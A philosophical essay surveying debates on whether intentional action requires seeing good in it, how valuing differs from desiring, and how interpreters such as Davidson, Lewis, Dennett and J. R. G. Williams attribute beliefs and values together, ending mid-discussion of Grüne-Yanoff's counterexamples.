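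Copp and Sobel argue that people can desire something without evaluating it. Their example is a small child who clearly wants her mother to pick her up and cuddle her, but is too young to think of anything as good or as a reason. They add that adults also want some things, such as being clean or avoiding silence, for no further reason. On their view, the radio man seems bizarre partly because his desire is so unusual and partly because we expect grown men to control their whims.

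This is a strong argument against Scanlon's theory of desire, but a weaker one against the claim about intelligibility. Suppose the radio man also looks up where radios are on sale, carries spare batteries and complains when a shop assistant stops him. Dispositions of this sort make it certain that he wants to turn radios on, and they let us predict his behaviour much better, but we still have no idea what he sees in it.

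The child is different, because we see immediately that the cuddle offers her warmth and comfort. She responds to it as comforting even though she has no word for comfort. This suggests that an agent's action can have a point even if she lacks the *concept* of something good, as long as the action offers her something that appeals to her and that we can recognise as appealing.

Perhaps, then, the radio man lacks a feeling. Smithies and Weiss argue that he has no reason to turn on radios because he doesn't feel attracted to turning them on. They are asking what it would be rational for him to do, but their diagnosis could also apply to intelligibility. They imagine him reflecting that he doesn't feel like listening to anything, doesn't enjoy turning the knobs and isn't helping anyone, and concluding that there is nothing to be said for what he is doing.

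A feeling of attraction would often make the action intelligible. If the man loved the click of the switch or the glow of the dial, we would think him eccentric but understand why he turned on the radio. He must be attracted to something about turning it on, though. If he only felt a strong pull towards the knob, he would know that he had the urge and might find it hard to resist, but he would be as puzzled as before about why he should give in to it. So an action can be intelligible without a judgement about what is good, but a stronger or more vivid urge is not enough to make it so.

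### Defending the guise of the good

Raz defends a version of the thesis that allows for many of these cases. His basic argument is that when people act intentionally, their beliefs about the action lead them to do it and guide them while they do it, so they are not merely watching themselves act. He takes this to show that they approve of the action, at least in some respect, in light of these beliefs, and so believe that it has some value.

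They don't need to have this thought at the time or to put it in those words. Raz describes a miner who votes against a plan to close his pit. He has no hope of saving it and would deny that his vote will do any good. "Just principles", he says. In Raz's sense of the word, the miner does see something good in his vote, because he thinks his principles require it. This doesn't distort the miner's view, but it shows how broad Raz's sense of "good" is.

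Raz also compares three explanations of why Jill killed Jim: she was jealous of him, a sudden rage made her do it, and she wanted to inherit his wealth. All three may be true, and Jill may know it. But only the last explains why she *decided* to kill him instead of resisting the urge. Raz argues that Setiya cannot account for this difference, since Jill can know what she was doing and why under each explanation. Setiya could answer that Jill treated the inheritance, but not her rage, as her reason. He would then have to say what treating something as a reason involves, beyond knowing that it moved her.

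For Raz, valuing something involves being ready to weigh it against other things. If Jill learned that she would never sleep soundly again after killing Jim, she would have to consider whether the money was worth it. The radio man also leaves a radio off when it is wired to a bomb, but he has no view about how much it matters that a radio should be on. He cannot say whether having two radios on would be better than having one on, or whether it is worth turning on a radio that someone will switch off in a minute.

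Raz accepts that the thesis has exceptions. People run their fingers through their hair without seeing any good in it, and a kleptomaniac may steal a tin of gherkins that she doesn't want. He therefore limits the thesis to actions done with an *independent intention*, his term for one that a person can have while not acting on it, like an intention to fly to New York next week. He also argues that many of the exceptions are not fully intentional, because people hardly attend to stroking their hair, the kleptomaniac's goal comes from an illness, and someone who kicks a chair in anger has partly lost control.

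That is plausible for the kick but less plausible for expressive actions in general. Jane might fetch a pair of scissors, choose the best photograph of Joan and carefully cut out the eyes. She would be in full control and acting on an intention formed in advance, but still without believing it would do any good.

Another of Raz's examples causes him more trouble. After a terrible accident outside his window, Jamie goes to look at the injured, although he knows that he can't help and that the sight will sicken him. He could resist the urge to look, so this isn't like kleptomania. Raz suggests that Jamie may see no reason to look only because he is confused about what a reason is, since satisfying such an urge might itself be a reason. But then the radio man would seem to have a reason of the same kind, and Quinn's example would lose its force. A simpler explanation is that Jamie wants to see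 what happened, and most of us understand that kind of curiosity even if we are ashamed of it.

Sergio Tenenbaum accounts differently for people who act against their own judgement. In *Appearances of the Good* (2007), he argues that a desire presents its object as good from a certain *perspective*, such as that of a gourmand, a good parent or an envious neighbour. In an example Boswell discusses, Sue throws stones at Ms S's boat out of envy. Damaging the boat looks good to her from the perspective of envy, and she can have that perspective without endorsing it. Similarly, one could say that hurting someone looks good from the perspective of spite, even to a woman who believes it is thoroughly bad.

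This fits Kirwin's example better than Raz's requirement that the agent believe there is some good in what she does. But it may make the thesis too easy to defend. If every motive, however vicious, comes with a perspective from which its object looks good, the thesis may mean only that people are attracted to what attracts them. *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad* (2018) warns that some of the main replies to examples of people pursuing the bad undermine the reasons for accepting the thesis.

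### Why "I should" is not enough

Boswell defends the link between acting for a reason and seeing a point in what one does, and he thinks the right form of the guise of the good explains it. He starts from the claim that if someone acts for a reason, in the sense that she could answer Anscombe's question "Why?", her action is intelligible *to her*. He calls this the *intelligibility constraint*.

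His main example is a true story from the radio programme *This American Life*. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. He does not recall even being sad at the time, but it occurred to him that he *should* kneel in the road and let the car hit him, so he knelt. The car stopped just in front of him, and when the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave said that he didn't know. About 25 years later he still had no explanation.

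If Dave's memory is right, he thought he should kneel but saw no point in it. This supports an objection Setiya raised against the guise of the good. Suppose we hear that a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles. That makes no sense, and it makes no more sense if we add that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. So seeing an action as good, or as what one should do, doesn't seem to make it intelligible.

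Boswell replies that the agent must see some *particular* kind of good in the action. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we will wonder where she got this idea, but we will understand what she is trying to do. But a man might put a green book on his roof because he will then have seventeen there, which seems to him the number he ought to have. He sees no particular kind of good in this, and even if we knew how he had come to believe that he ought to have seventeen, we would still feel that it could not be his whole reason.

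Pointing to a feature of an action does not always make it intelligible either. Boswell borrows an example from Philip Clark in which someone spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh slightly more than the right. The paint does make the shoe heavier, but we can't see why he wants that. If he were making a work of art about asymmetry, or if someone were about to weigh his shoes in a game, the same effect would give the action an obvious point.

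The agent doesn't even have to believe that the good is really there. Boswell imagines a prisoner who has a desperate feeling that she will be free of her dungeon if she turns a knob, although she knows that the door is locked. We understand why she turns it, but if she had only a blind urge to turn it, neither we nor she would understand why. The example also counts against Raz's requirement that the agent believe the action has some value.

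A similar distinction helps explain Stocker's exhausted man, who sees how much good he could do and is unmoved. Boswell discusses a miser who agrees that giving his employees a bonus would be charitable but is also unmoved. He suggests that the miser accepts a proposition about charity without really feeling or recognising its value. On this view, seeing the good in an action is more like seeing that a joke is funny than like accepting someone's word that it is.

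Boswell's criticism is of the *attitudinal* form of the guise of the good, on which wanting something presents it as good in roughly the way that believing something presents it as true. The goodness lies in the attitude and need not be part of what the person has in mind. Boswell prefers the *assertoric* view, on which being motivated to do something is more like believing or perceiving that it is good in some way, so that its goodness is part of what the person has in mind.

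He argues that the attitudinal view cannot explain intelligibility. An action is intelligible to someone because she is aware of some particular good in it, and whatever she is aware of must be part of what she has in mind. Sue might not know that she is envious. She may think only that Ms S is at fault and needs humbling. Her envy would then help other people understand why she throws the stones, but it would not be the point *she* sees in throwing them.

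This is a good reason to distinguish what makes sense to Sue from what makes sense to us, but it doesn't show that an action has a point only if the agent is aware of it. Copp and Sobel use the philosopher Michael Smith's example of a vain man who walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He would sincerely deny that he goes there to look at himself. But once we notice that he always faces the mirror and stops going when someone removes it, we understand him better than he understands himself. The same may be true of Huck when he protects Jim.

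Dave's story is not conclusive either, because he said that kneeling "seemed to make perfect sense" at the time. He may have seen some point in it that he could not recall when the driver asked. But the story of the coffee and Sophocles supports the same conclusion without relying on anyone's memory. We don't come to understand an action just by learning that the agent thought she had a reason for it.

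### What Ana could have seen in laughing

These objections refute the strongest version of the claim that intelligibility requires values. A person can do something for a reason without believing that it is good, and can do something intentionally and understandably without acting for a reason. But the objections do not refute a weaker version, which says that to understand an action as done for a reason, we have to identify something in particular about it that appealed to the person and see how that could appeal to someone.

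Boswell would say that whatever appeals to her in this way is a kind of good. But such things must include hurting an enemy, so calling them all goods uses "good" very broadly. Intelligibility does require values if we use the word that broadly, but on a narrower use it requires only that we connect the action with something people can care about, for better or worse. How an observer attributes values and beliefs together is a separate problem.

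Ana could explain her laugh in several ways. She tells us its point if she says, "I thought he'd leave my friend alone if he saw how ridiculous he looked", or "I wanted to see him go red", even if she thinks the second motive was petty. If she says, "I was so angry that it came out as a laugh", we can understand the laugh as an expression of anger, much like Jane's attack on the photograph. But if she says, "It just seemed like the thing to do", she is in Dave's position, and neither she nor her colleagues will understand why she did it. If she was merely giggly and the laugh escaped her, it had no point.

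The Ana who has only an urge to step in is harder to classify, because she can say "It would help him", as a loyal friend would. But like the radio man, she may treat her friend's trouble only as a trigger. One way to find out is to ask whether she would want to know about trouble she had not noticed. A loyal friend would want to be told, since he may need her help. Someone with a mere urge has no such reason to want to know, and may prefer not to if she finds the urge a nuisance.

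If Ana does want to know, then helping her friend has a point for her and is more than a way to get rid of an urge. That doesn't show how much he matters to her. A person can see the point of something and want it badly while thinking it isn't worth wanting, as Ana might if she laughed only to see her manager go red.

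## The difference between valuing something and wanting it

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) uses the example of a squash player to show that people can want something without valuing it at all. The player is losing badly and suddenly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Unlike the radio man, he can say why this attracts him. The blow would hurt the man who is humiliating him. But when he works out what to do, he gives the injury no weight in favour of the blow, not even a small weight that the prospect of a criminal record outweighs.

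Watson also compares two men who give up sex. One decides that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him, although he sees some value in sex and thinks he is losing something. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he thinks he is losing nothing. His desires may still make him miserable, which gives him a reason to relieve them, but a cold shower would do that as well as sex. This suggests a rough test, that someone values what she wants if she would not be just as content to stop wanting it. Most of us value eating by this test, because we would be uneasy about living on tasteless capsules and never feeling hungry.

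People often value two things but want the one they value less more strongly. Ana may think her friend matters more than her promotion, yet lie awake at night thinking about the promotion. So we can't work out what she values from the strength of her desires. A list of the things she wants wouldn't be enough either, because it would leave out why she wants them. She may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be healthy or because she enjoys meals.

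### What valuing adds

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that "valuing is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck, 2023, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*). On this view, a smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking, because he doesn't want to want it. Lewis then defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

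The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already described a problem case for this proposal. A man is curious about what heroin addiction is like, so he wants to want heroin, but he doesn't value it. Lewis could reply that the man wants the craving only to satisfy his curiosity, and that valuing something requires wanting to desire it for its own sake.

Frankfurt was more interested in a stronger *higher-order desire*, the desire for a particular desire to move one to act. The curious man need not have this, because he may want to feel the craving without giving in to it. Frankfurt used such desires to explain what it is to identify with a desire, an idea Williams also used in his account of character. Other philosophers have used them to explain valuing. However, Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, note that Frankfurt came to deny that the idea could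 explain this.

In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, a student choosing between two subjects. She stays up at night reading about the first, but whenever she thinks about it she concludes that she ought to study the second, and she wishes she could stop wanting to study the first. According to Knobe, most people see her desire for the first subject as closer to her true self. A defender of higher-order desires can fairly reply that what someone is really like and what she values are different questions, but this doesn't explain why her wish to change should have more authority than the desire she wants to change.

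Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a higher-order desire is just another desire, and a person may not care whether it is satisfied. Frankfurt answers that someone can commit herself to a desire *decisively*, so that no question remains about what she wants at any higher level. Watson replies that merely refusing to go to a higher level is arbitrary. If the commitment is more than that, then it explains what the higher-order desire was supposed to explain, namely what makes a desire the person's own. He adds that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

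Watson therefore connects valuing with judging something good. He follows Plato, who thought such judgements could themselves motivate people, whereas Hume thought that reason only works out how to get what we already want. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life" when she is calm and not deceiving herself. He admits that the idea that most people have a worked-out plan of life is partly a fiction, but he thinks we all have long-term aims and principles we are willing to defend. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* mentions the worry that children and people with Alzheimer's disease, who seem to value things, have trouble meeting even this standard.

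Huck Finn is a harder case for this account because he can make such judgements, yet he protects Jim while believing that it is wrong to help him escape. Jim's safety guides what Huck does and feels, which is good evidence that Huck values it. Watson's best reply is that Huck condemns helping a slave to escape but has never condemned caring about Jim. If someone asked Huck in a cool moment what makes life good, he might well mention his days on the raft with Jim.

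The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that valuing something involves wanting it and having a policy of treating that desire as a source of justified ends when one deliberates. This helps explain how people choose between options they judge equally worthwhile. A student may think medicine and teaching equally worthwhile, choose medicine, and from then on give weight to what would make her a good doctor. But Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason to act. For example, a woman might have resolved years ago to outdo her sister and still plan her career around it, though she now thinks it worthless. It would be odd to say that she values outdoing her sister.

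Bratman could reply that a policy she regards as worthless is not one by which she governs her life. Sayre-McCord and Smith suspect that this kind of reply reintroduces the judgement of worth he was trying to avoid. They think someone values a thing if she wants it and believes it is good. This seems right about the woman and her sister, but the student's case shows that a policy can still determine how much weight a person gives to one good thing rather than another.

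Samuel Scheffler complains that accounts of this sort leave out how valuing something makes us emotionally vulnerable. As Jahn and Beck report, he thinks valuing something involves at least four elements:

- a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on what happens
- a disposition to experience those emotions as deserved
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

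The third element helps with a type of case Watson describes. A woman whose upbringing taught her that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving her husband, though she sees no good reason to stay. She doesn't think she deserves the guilt, so it doesn't show that she values the marriage.

Jahn and Beck offer a counterexample to Scheffler's account. Barak is so depressed that his partner Abby's successes and troubles hardly affect him, but he sincerely says that he still values their relationship. Scheffler can reply that depression keeps Barak's feelings from showing but has not destroyed his susceptibility to them. Whether this is right depends on how Barak would respond if the depression lifted. Scheffler's account is still the most useful of these for explaining what people do, because it covers their feelings and deliberation as well as their choices.

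### How a value explains

A value makes certain facts count as reasons, which is why the loyal and disloyal people Fileva describes can see the same facts and act differently. Values also determine which of these reasons matter more when they conflict.

A person's *valuational system*, as Watson calls it, is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead to her judgement of what to do all things considered. If Ana values her friend more than her promotion, she will judge that she ought to speak. But the promotion still counts, as sex does for the man who gives it up with some regret. We can therefore expect her to look for a way to help her friend without losing the promotion, perhaps by talking to the manager in private. If the promotion did not matter to her, she would have no reason to take that trouble.

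This differs from having two urges. When the squash player resists the urge to hit his opponent with his racquet, he has nothing to regret, because he has not given up anything he values. If Ana speaks and loses the promotion, she may be sure she did the right thing and still mind losing it.

### Loyalty in private and in public

On Sunday evening, Ana's friend shows her the report he will present the next day. She tells him that the argument is weak and that he should cut half of it. On Monday the manager attacks the report, and Ana defends it. We would expect both the criticism and the defence from a loyal friend. On Sunday her friend still had time to improve the report, but by Monday a second critic would only have made things worse for him.

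Someone who recorded only Ana's behaviour could note that she criticises her friend's work in private and defends it in front of the manager. Both tendencies are real, and they may predict what she does with his next report. The observer could add that she covers his shifts when his daughter is ill, but refused to cover a third one when he was merely hungover. However long the list becomes, it doesn't explain what these acts have in common or predict what she will do in a situation that isn't on it. But because we know that Ana is loyal, we can expect that if he is offered a job in another city, she will consider whether the move would be good for him, even though she would miss him.

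The same list could describe a different person, such as another colleague whose bonus depends on the team's reports. He might criticise a draft on Sunday and defend it on Monday, as Ana does, and cover a shift if the work would otherwise be late. But if the friend moved to another team, this colleague would lose interest in the friend's reports, whereas Ana would still offer to read them.

A follower of Ryle could replace the list with one broad tendency: Ana does whatever she thinks will help her friend. This description restores unity, but only by mentioning what she is trying to achieve, so it describes a reason-responsive disposition rather than a set of behavioural tendencies. It also leaves out much of what her friendship explains. For example, she may be indignant when strangers mock him, even if he will never hear of it and she can do nothing about it.

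Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives an example of a wish that no action could serve. A man hopes, for his best friend's sake, that the friend is right about the chemical make-up of a strange substance on a distant planet. He might not care about the substance otherwise. Milligan says that such a wish has "borrowed seriousness". We can understand the wish because we know what the friend means to him, though it may never affect what he does.

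### Acting against a value

At the next meeting, the manager humiliates Ana's friend again. She thinks she ought to object, but she is afraid of losing her promotion and says nothing. This is *weakness of will*, which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best to do.

Ana stays silent out of fear, but her loyalty explains how she reacts afterwards. She is ashamed, apologises to her friend that afternoon, and writes to the manager to correct the facts. Before the next meeting, she makes notes to make it easier to speak. Someone who had decided that the promotion was more important might also be sorry that the friend had suffered, but she would have no reason to think that she had let herself down.

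Ana might not have judged at the time that she ought to speak. Watson points out that a desire can affect our judgement while it lasts. Frightened of the manager, Ana might sincerely think that objecting would be childish, and then see on the way home that this was an excuse. She would have acted in line with her judgement in the meeting but against the one she makes in a cool moment. She would have much the same reason to apologise, and also a reason to distrust her judgement when she is frightened.

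Regret is only weak evidence of what a person values. Someone may feel guilty about moving away from her family just because of how they brought her up. If Ana's guilt were like this, anything that made it go away would satisfy her, as a cold shower might satisfy the man who thinks his desires are the devil's work. But if she values her friend, she will want to make up for what she did, even if the guilt would soon have faded on its own.

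Ana could also apologise only because she knows that people expect it. Michael Smith, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires answering a third-person letter in the third person, and have no wish to do so. Ana might likewise know what people expect of a loyal friend without caring whether she does it. The letter to the manager is better evidence than the apology, because it helps her friend and she could lose something by sending it.

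### How much failure can an attribution survive?

According to Watson, if a person never felt inclined to act on a supposed value when it was relevant, that would show that she didn't hold it. Most people, including Barak for much of his story, are somewhere between this complete lack of inclination and perfect consistency.

At first, Barak works hard at his relationship with Abby and takes her needs seriously. Then his health and his job get worse, and he starts forgetting what she needs and sometimes lacks the strength to settle arguments. When they talk about this, he says that he still values the relationship, and he remains willing to work at it. Later he becomes severely depressed. By then he has almost none of the dispositions we expect of someone who values a partner, but he would still sincerely say that he values her.

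Jahn and Beck use the case to distinguish two views. On the *surface account*, to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. Barak therefore values the relationship at first and no longer does once he is severely depressed, and it is unclear whether he values it in the period between. On the *layer account*, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable, and that state normally causes the dispositions. So Barak may value the relationship throughout, and his sincere statement is evidence that he does.

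But Barak's statement can't settle the matter by itself. Jahn and Beck discuss a teacher who readily says that boys and girls can be equally good at maths, but regularly overestimates the boys and has to force herself to appreciate the girls' work. She may be sincere, but what she says is a poor guide to how she will treat her pupils, and Barak could be equally wrong about himself.

Jahn and Beck leave open which account is right, but they expect the debate to depend partly on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. If we want to explain Barak's behaviour, it matters whether he would start caring for Abby again if a drug cured his depression. If he would, it seems right to say that his value survived, much as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. Jahn and Beck mention this possibility but set it aside because they define a disposition by a simple conditional, and the wrapped glass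 is a good reason not to define it that way. While he is depressed, though, the value may explain little more than what he says and why he would return to his old habits if he recovered.

Smith discusses people like Stocker's exhausted man, who sees how much good he could do but is unmoved. Smith concludes that someone who judges an action desirable will either have some motivation to do it or be irrational, and he compares such failures with the way tiredness or despair can stop people from drawing obvious inferences. His argument suggests that when someone fails in a smaller way to act on a supposed value, we should ask what stopped them. In Ana's case it was fear. If she were rested and unafraid, and her friend needed only a kind word, her silence would be much stronger evidence that he doesn't matter to her.

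Some failures to act are evidence of how much a person values something, not of whether she values it. If Ana helps her friend whenever this means only an awkward minute, but never when it would risk her promotion, she may well value him but value the promotion more. If she also judges the promotion more important, she isn't weak-willed when she doesn't help him.

A value does not have to last. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a student who comes home from college a vegetarian and a socialist, then a vegan and a communist, and before long a meat-eating libertarian. On their account, she can value socialism for as long as she wants it and believes it is good, even though her father could not rely on her holding the same views next month. By contrast, an alcoholic's desire to drink may last for decades and be central to who she is, even if she never thinks drinking is good.

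The claim that someone values something becomes doubtful when each failure to act on it needs a new excuse and another value explains the whole pattern better, though no particular number of failures shows that the claim is false. Suppose Ana stays silent at meeting after meeting and apologises to her friend each time, but only when other people can hear. She never writes to the manager, and she stops asking how her friend is once nobody is watching. Valuing her reputation as a loyal friend would explain both the public apologies and the private neglect. We should then conclude that she values that reputation rather than her friend, even if she sincerely tells us otherwise.

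## How values and beliefs are attributed together

What people do depends on both what they value and what they believe, so any conclusion about one relies on an assumption about the other. For example, if Ana stops asking how her friend is, she may still value him but think that he wants to be left alone. Her behaviour counts against her valuing him only if she knows that he still needs her.

Suppose a man picks up a can of paint and drinks from it. He may want juice and believe that somebody has stored juice in the can. Or he may know that it contains paint and want to drink paint, win a bet or kill himself. Each explanation pairs a desire with a belief, and each pair would make drinking sensible.

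Watching him for longer only partly settles what he believed and wanted. If he spits the paint out, perhaps he expected juice, or perhaps he wanted to taste paint and found it worse than he had hoped. If he says "I thought it was juice", we learn what he believed only if we assume that he wants to tell the truth and means by "juice" what we do. New observations rule out many pairs of beliefs and desires, but an interpreter can usually keep a given desire by changing the beliefs that go with it.

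The problem is especially pressing for *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best interpreted by attributing them. If the paint and juice interpretations fit the man's behaviour equally well, an interpretationist has to say what makes one better.

### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett on breaking the tie

Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or opinions. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. But whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe, so she has two unknowns, as we do with the man and the paint. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is, by the interpreter's own standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

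This leaves room for mistakes. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, discusses Davidson's example of a man who is looking at a ketch but has every reason to think it is a yawl. (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) Someone may have disguised the boat, or a usually reliable friend may have taught him the wrong way to tell the two apart. A charitable interpreter doesn't hold such errors against him. She also assumes that he shares many of her desires. Davidson's examples include warmth, love, security, success and the avoidance of pain.

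The American philosopher David Lewis poses a harder problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain and his history, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He then asks how the physical facts determine the rest. He is asking what makes it true that Karl wants something, not how anyone could find out. Looking inside the paint drinker's head would therefore not solve this problem, because we would still have to say what makes one of his brain states a belief about juice.

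Lewis proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation, which he takes from common sense about people. Four of them mainly concern language. For example, Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes, and the meanings of his sentences should follow reasonably simple rules. The other two bear directly on values:

- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, his action should have the highest *expected utility* of those open to him. To calculate this, we multiply the value he places on each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is, and add up the results.
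- *Charity*: Karl's beliefs should be roughly those that our own way of learning would produce from his evidence. His desires should be roughly those that our most basic values would produce in someone with his beliefs.

Lewis says "approximately" because upbringing can affect even basic values, so Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. He also thinks a method borrowed from Davidson would rely too heavily on speech. He would rather infer Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating talk as one more kind of behaviour, and only then work out what his words mean.

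Dennett is more concerned with prediction. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, or more easily by assuming that it will work as it was designed to. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls these the physical stance and the design stance, and adds a third, the *intentional stance*. Here we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. People's basic desires include survival, food, comfort, entertainment and the absence of pain. We judge an interpretation by what the agent has had the chance to learn and by how well the predictions turn out.

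To attribute a false belief or a strange desire to someone, we need what Dennett calls a special story. A biologist he knew once took a telephone call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Dennett doubts that we would accept that the man really thought rabbits were birds without hearing more about how he came to think so. Similarly, we need a story about either the paint drinker's mistake or his taste for paint, and the story about the mistake is usually simpler.

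Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. He applies it even to a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. But the clam could simply have a tendency to close when touched, so a few successful predictions don't show that it responds to reasons. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest a stricter standard, that a good interpretation should predict accurately, without much difficulty, and in many circumstances that we can specify independently. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" fails this standard because nobody can specify independently when an apple will want to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does better because we can predict that she will not want more after several cups but may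 want some tomorrow.

All three philosophers would normally conclude that the man wanted juice. But charity towards his beliefs can conflict with charity towards his desires. Suppose he is a decorator who opened the can an hour ago and has been painting from it since. He surely knows what is in it, but we also assume that he doesn't want to drink paint. An interpreter should then look for an explanation that fits both assumptions, such as a bet. If she finds none, she has to choose between attributing an unusual desire and a bizarre mistake, and none of the three gives her a rule for weighing one against the other.

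Lewis accepts that there may be no single right answer when every interpretation breaks some constraint. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about someone's beliefs and desires. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is only a credo, as Lewis himself calls it.

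### Why consistency is not enough

Chalmers writes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that the most familiar version of this approach appeals to means-end rationality, which is doing what serves one's ends given one's beliefs. Means-end rationality is much too weak a constraint to settle what a person values.

Suppose the man with the can thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it holds juice and a 5 per cent chance that it holds paint. He values drinking juice at 1, drinking paint at −10 and drinking nothing at 0. The expected utility of drinking is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × −10) = 0.45, which is more than 0, so he drinks. An interpreter could instead swap juice and paint, so that the man thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the can holds paint and a 5 per cent chance that it holds juice, and values drinking paint at 1 and drinking juice at −10. The expected utility of drinking is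 still 0.45. If the interpreter makes the same swap in all the man's beliefs and desires, and in what he means by the two words, every expected utility stays the same. The man is equally consistent on both interpretations, and none of his choices can distinguish them.

Pautz (2021) describes a similar case. Sally, an early human who has no language, sees a ripe tomato and picks it. The ordinary interpretation is that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it. A perverse interpretation is that she believes a lump of mud is there and wants to eat mud. Both interpretations explain why she picks the tomato.

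Pautz discusses the theory of J. R. G. Williams (not Bernard Williams, who wrote about character). In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) first uses the functions of a person's bodily states to determine what she perceives and how she means to move. For example, one of Sally's visual states has the biological function of responding to round red things, so it represents a round red thing and cannot be reinterpreted as representing mud. The correct interpretation of the states between perception and movement is then the one that makes her most rational.

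"Rational" here covers both structural and substantive rationality. A person is *structurally rational* if her attitudes fit together, for example if she takes the means to her ends. She is *substantively rational* if her attitudes respond to the reasons she has. If Sally believes in the mud, she is structurally rational but ignores what she can see. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams treats subtler cases the same way. An interpreter could give each of Sally's concepts a bizarre meaning and arrange for the errors to cancel out, so that her thoughts are still true in exactly the same circumstances. But Sally would then be explaining what she sees by strange properties that explain nothing, and so would be less responsive to her evidence.

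Evidence may settle what Sally believes without settling what she values. She might see that the fruit in front of her is a tomato and pick it because she wants fewer red things on the vine. When she eats it, we could say that she wants its seeds to be in the dark. These desires fit what she does and don't require any false beliefs. They seem absurd because we can't see what would attract her to either outcome, whereas we know what attracts a hungry person to a tomato. Many interpretationists therefore require that we be able to see a point in an agent's ends, which brings a version of the guise of the good into the theory of interpretation.

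Pautz suggests explaining this by the reasons that conscious experiences give people to want things, as severe pain gives a person a reason to want it to stop. So the best interpretation will attribute desires that are reasonable given what someone feels. If Sally's hunger gives her a reason to eat, she responds better to her reasons by wanting food than by wanting seeds in the dark. Lewis's shared basic values and Dennett's list of ordinary desires also exclude the strange ends, though they do less to explain why those ends are strange.

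The same point applies to Ana. Someone could consistently explain everything she has done by claiming that she wants to ruin her friend and believes that covering his shifts and correcting the facts will harm him. But the friend thanks her, his daughter recovers and his standing in the team improves, so Ana would have to keep misreading what she sees. She would also need a reason to want him ruined, such as a grievance, and nobody has found one.

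Pautz notes that Williams offers no master argument for making rationality part of what determines beliefs and desires, so support for the theory depends on whether it attributes the right attitudes in particular cases. It is certainly right about Sally, but she is very like us, so a theory that simply attributed familiar attitudes to everyone would also be right about her.

### McDowell and Grüne-Yanoff on reasons and norms

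So far rationality has been a way to choose between interpretations, but John McDowell, a philosopher influenced by Davidson, thought that it also determines what kind of explanation we are giving. In a passage from 1985 that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, he says that beliefs and desires belong in explanations in which things are intelligible because they are "revealed to be, or to approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". He contrasts this with explaining something as an instance of how things generally tend to happen. If he is right, no law-based explanation, however accurate, could make an action intelligible in this way. We could learn from a law that people in Ana's state laugh, but not that laughing made sense given what she cared about.

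McDowell's view goes further than Hempel's reply to Dray, which treated rationality as another disposition people happen to have. McDowell holds that what people *ought* to do is part of what makes their actions understandable.

Grüne-Yanoff disagrees. He distinguishes two requirements on an explanation by beliefs and desires. The *rationality requirement*, which he attributes to Davidson, McDowell and Dennett, is that the explanation should make the agent appear as rational as possible. The *intelligibility requirement* is only that some general rule should lead from the agent's attitudes to the intention or belief being explained. The rule must not allow just any conclusion, since it would then explain nothing. He argues that only the intelligibility requirement is necessary, and gives three examples of good explanations that violate the rationality requirement.

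The first comes from an experiment that Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro published in 1971. They laid out four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, and told people that each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. They then asked which cards people would turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has an even number on its other side. The correct answer is the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people chose only the A. A simple explanation is that they can reason from "if A, then even" and "A" to "even", but don't use the equally valid step from "not even" to "not A".

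The second is a wishful thinker. Suppose a woman stands in the rain and sincerely says that it isn't raining. We then learn that she believes rain will ruin her daughter's wedding and can't bear the thought of it. Her denial becomes understandable if we assume that she rejects beliefs whose consequences she hates, although no theory of good reasoning recommends doing so.

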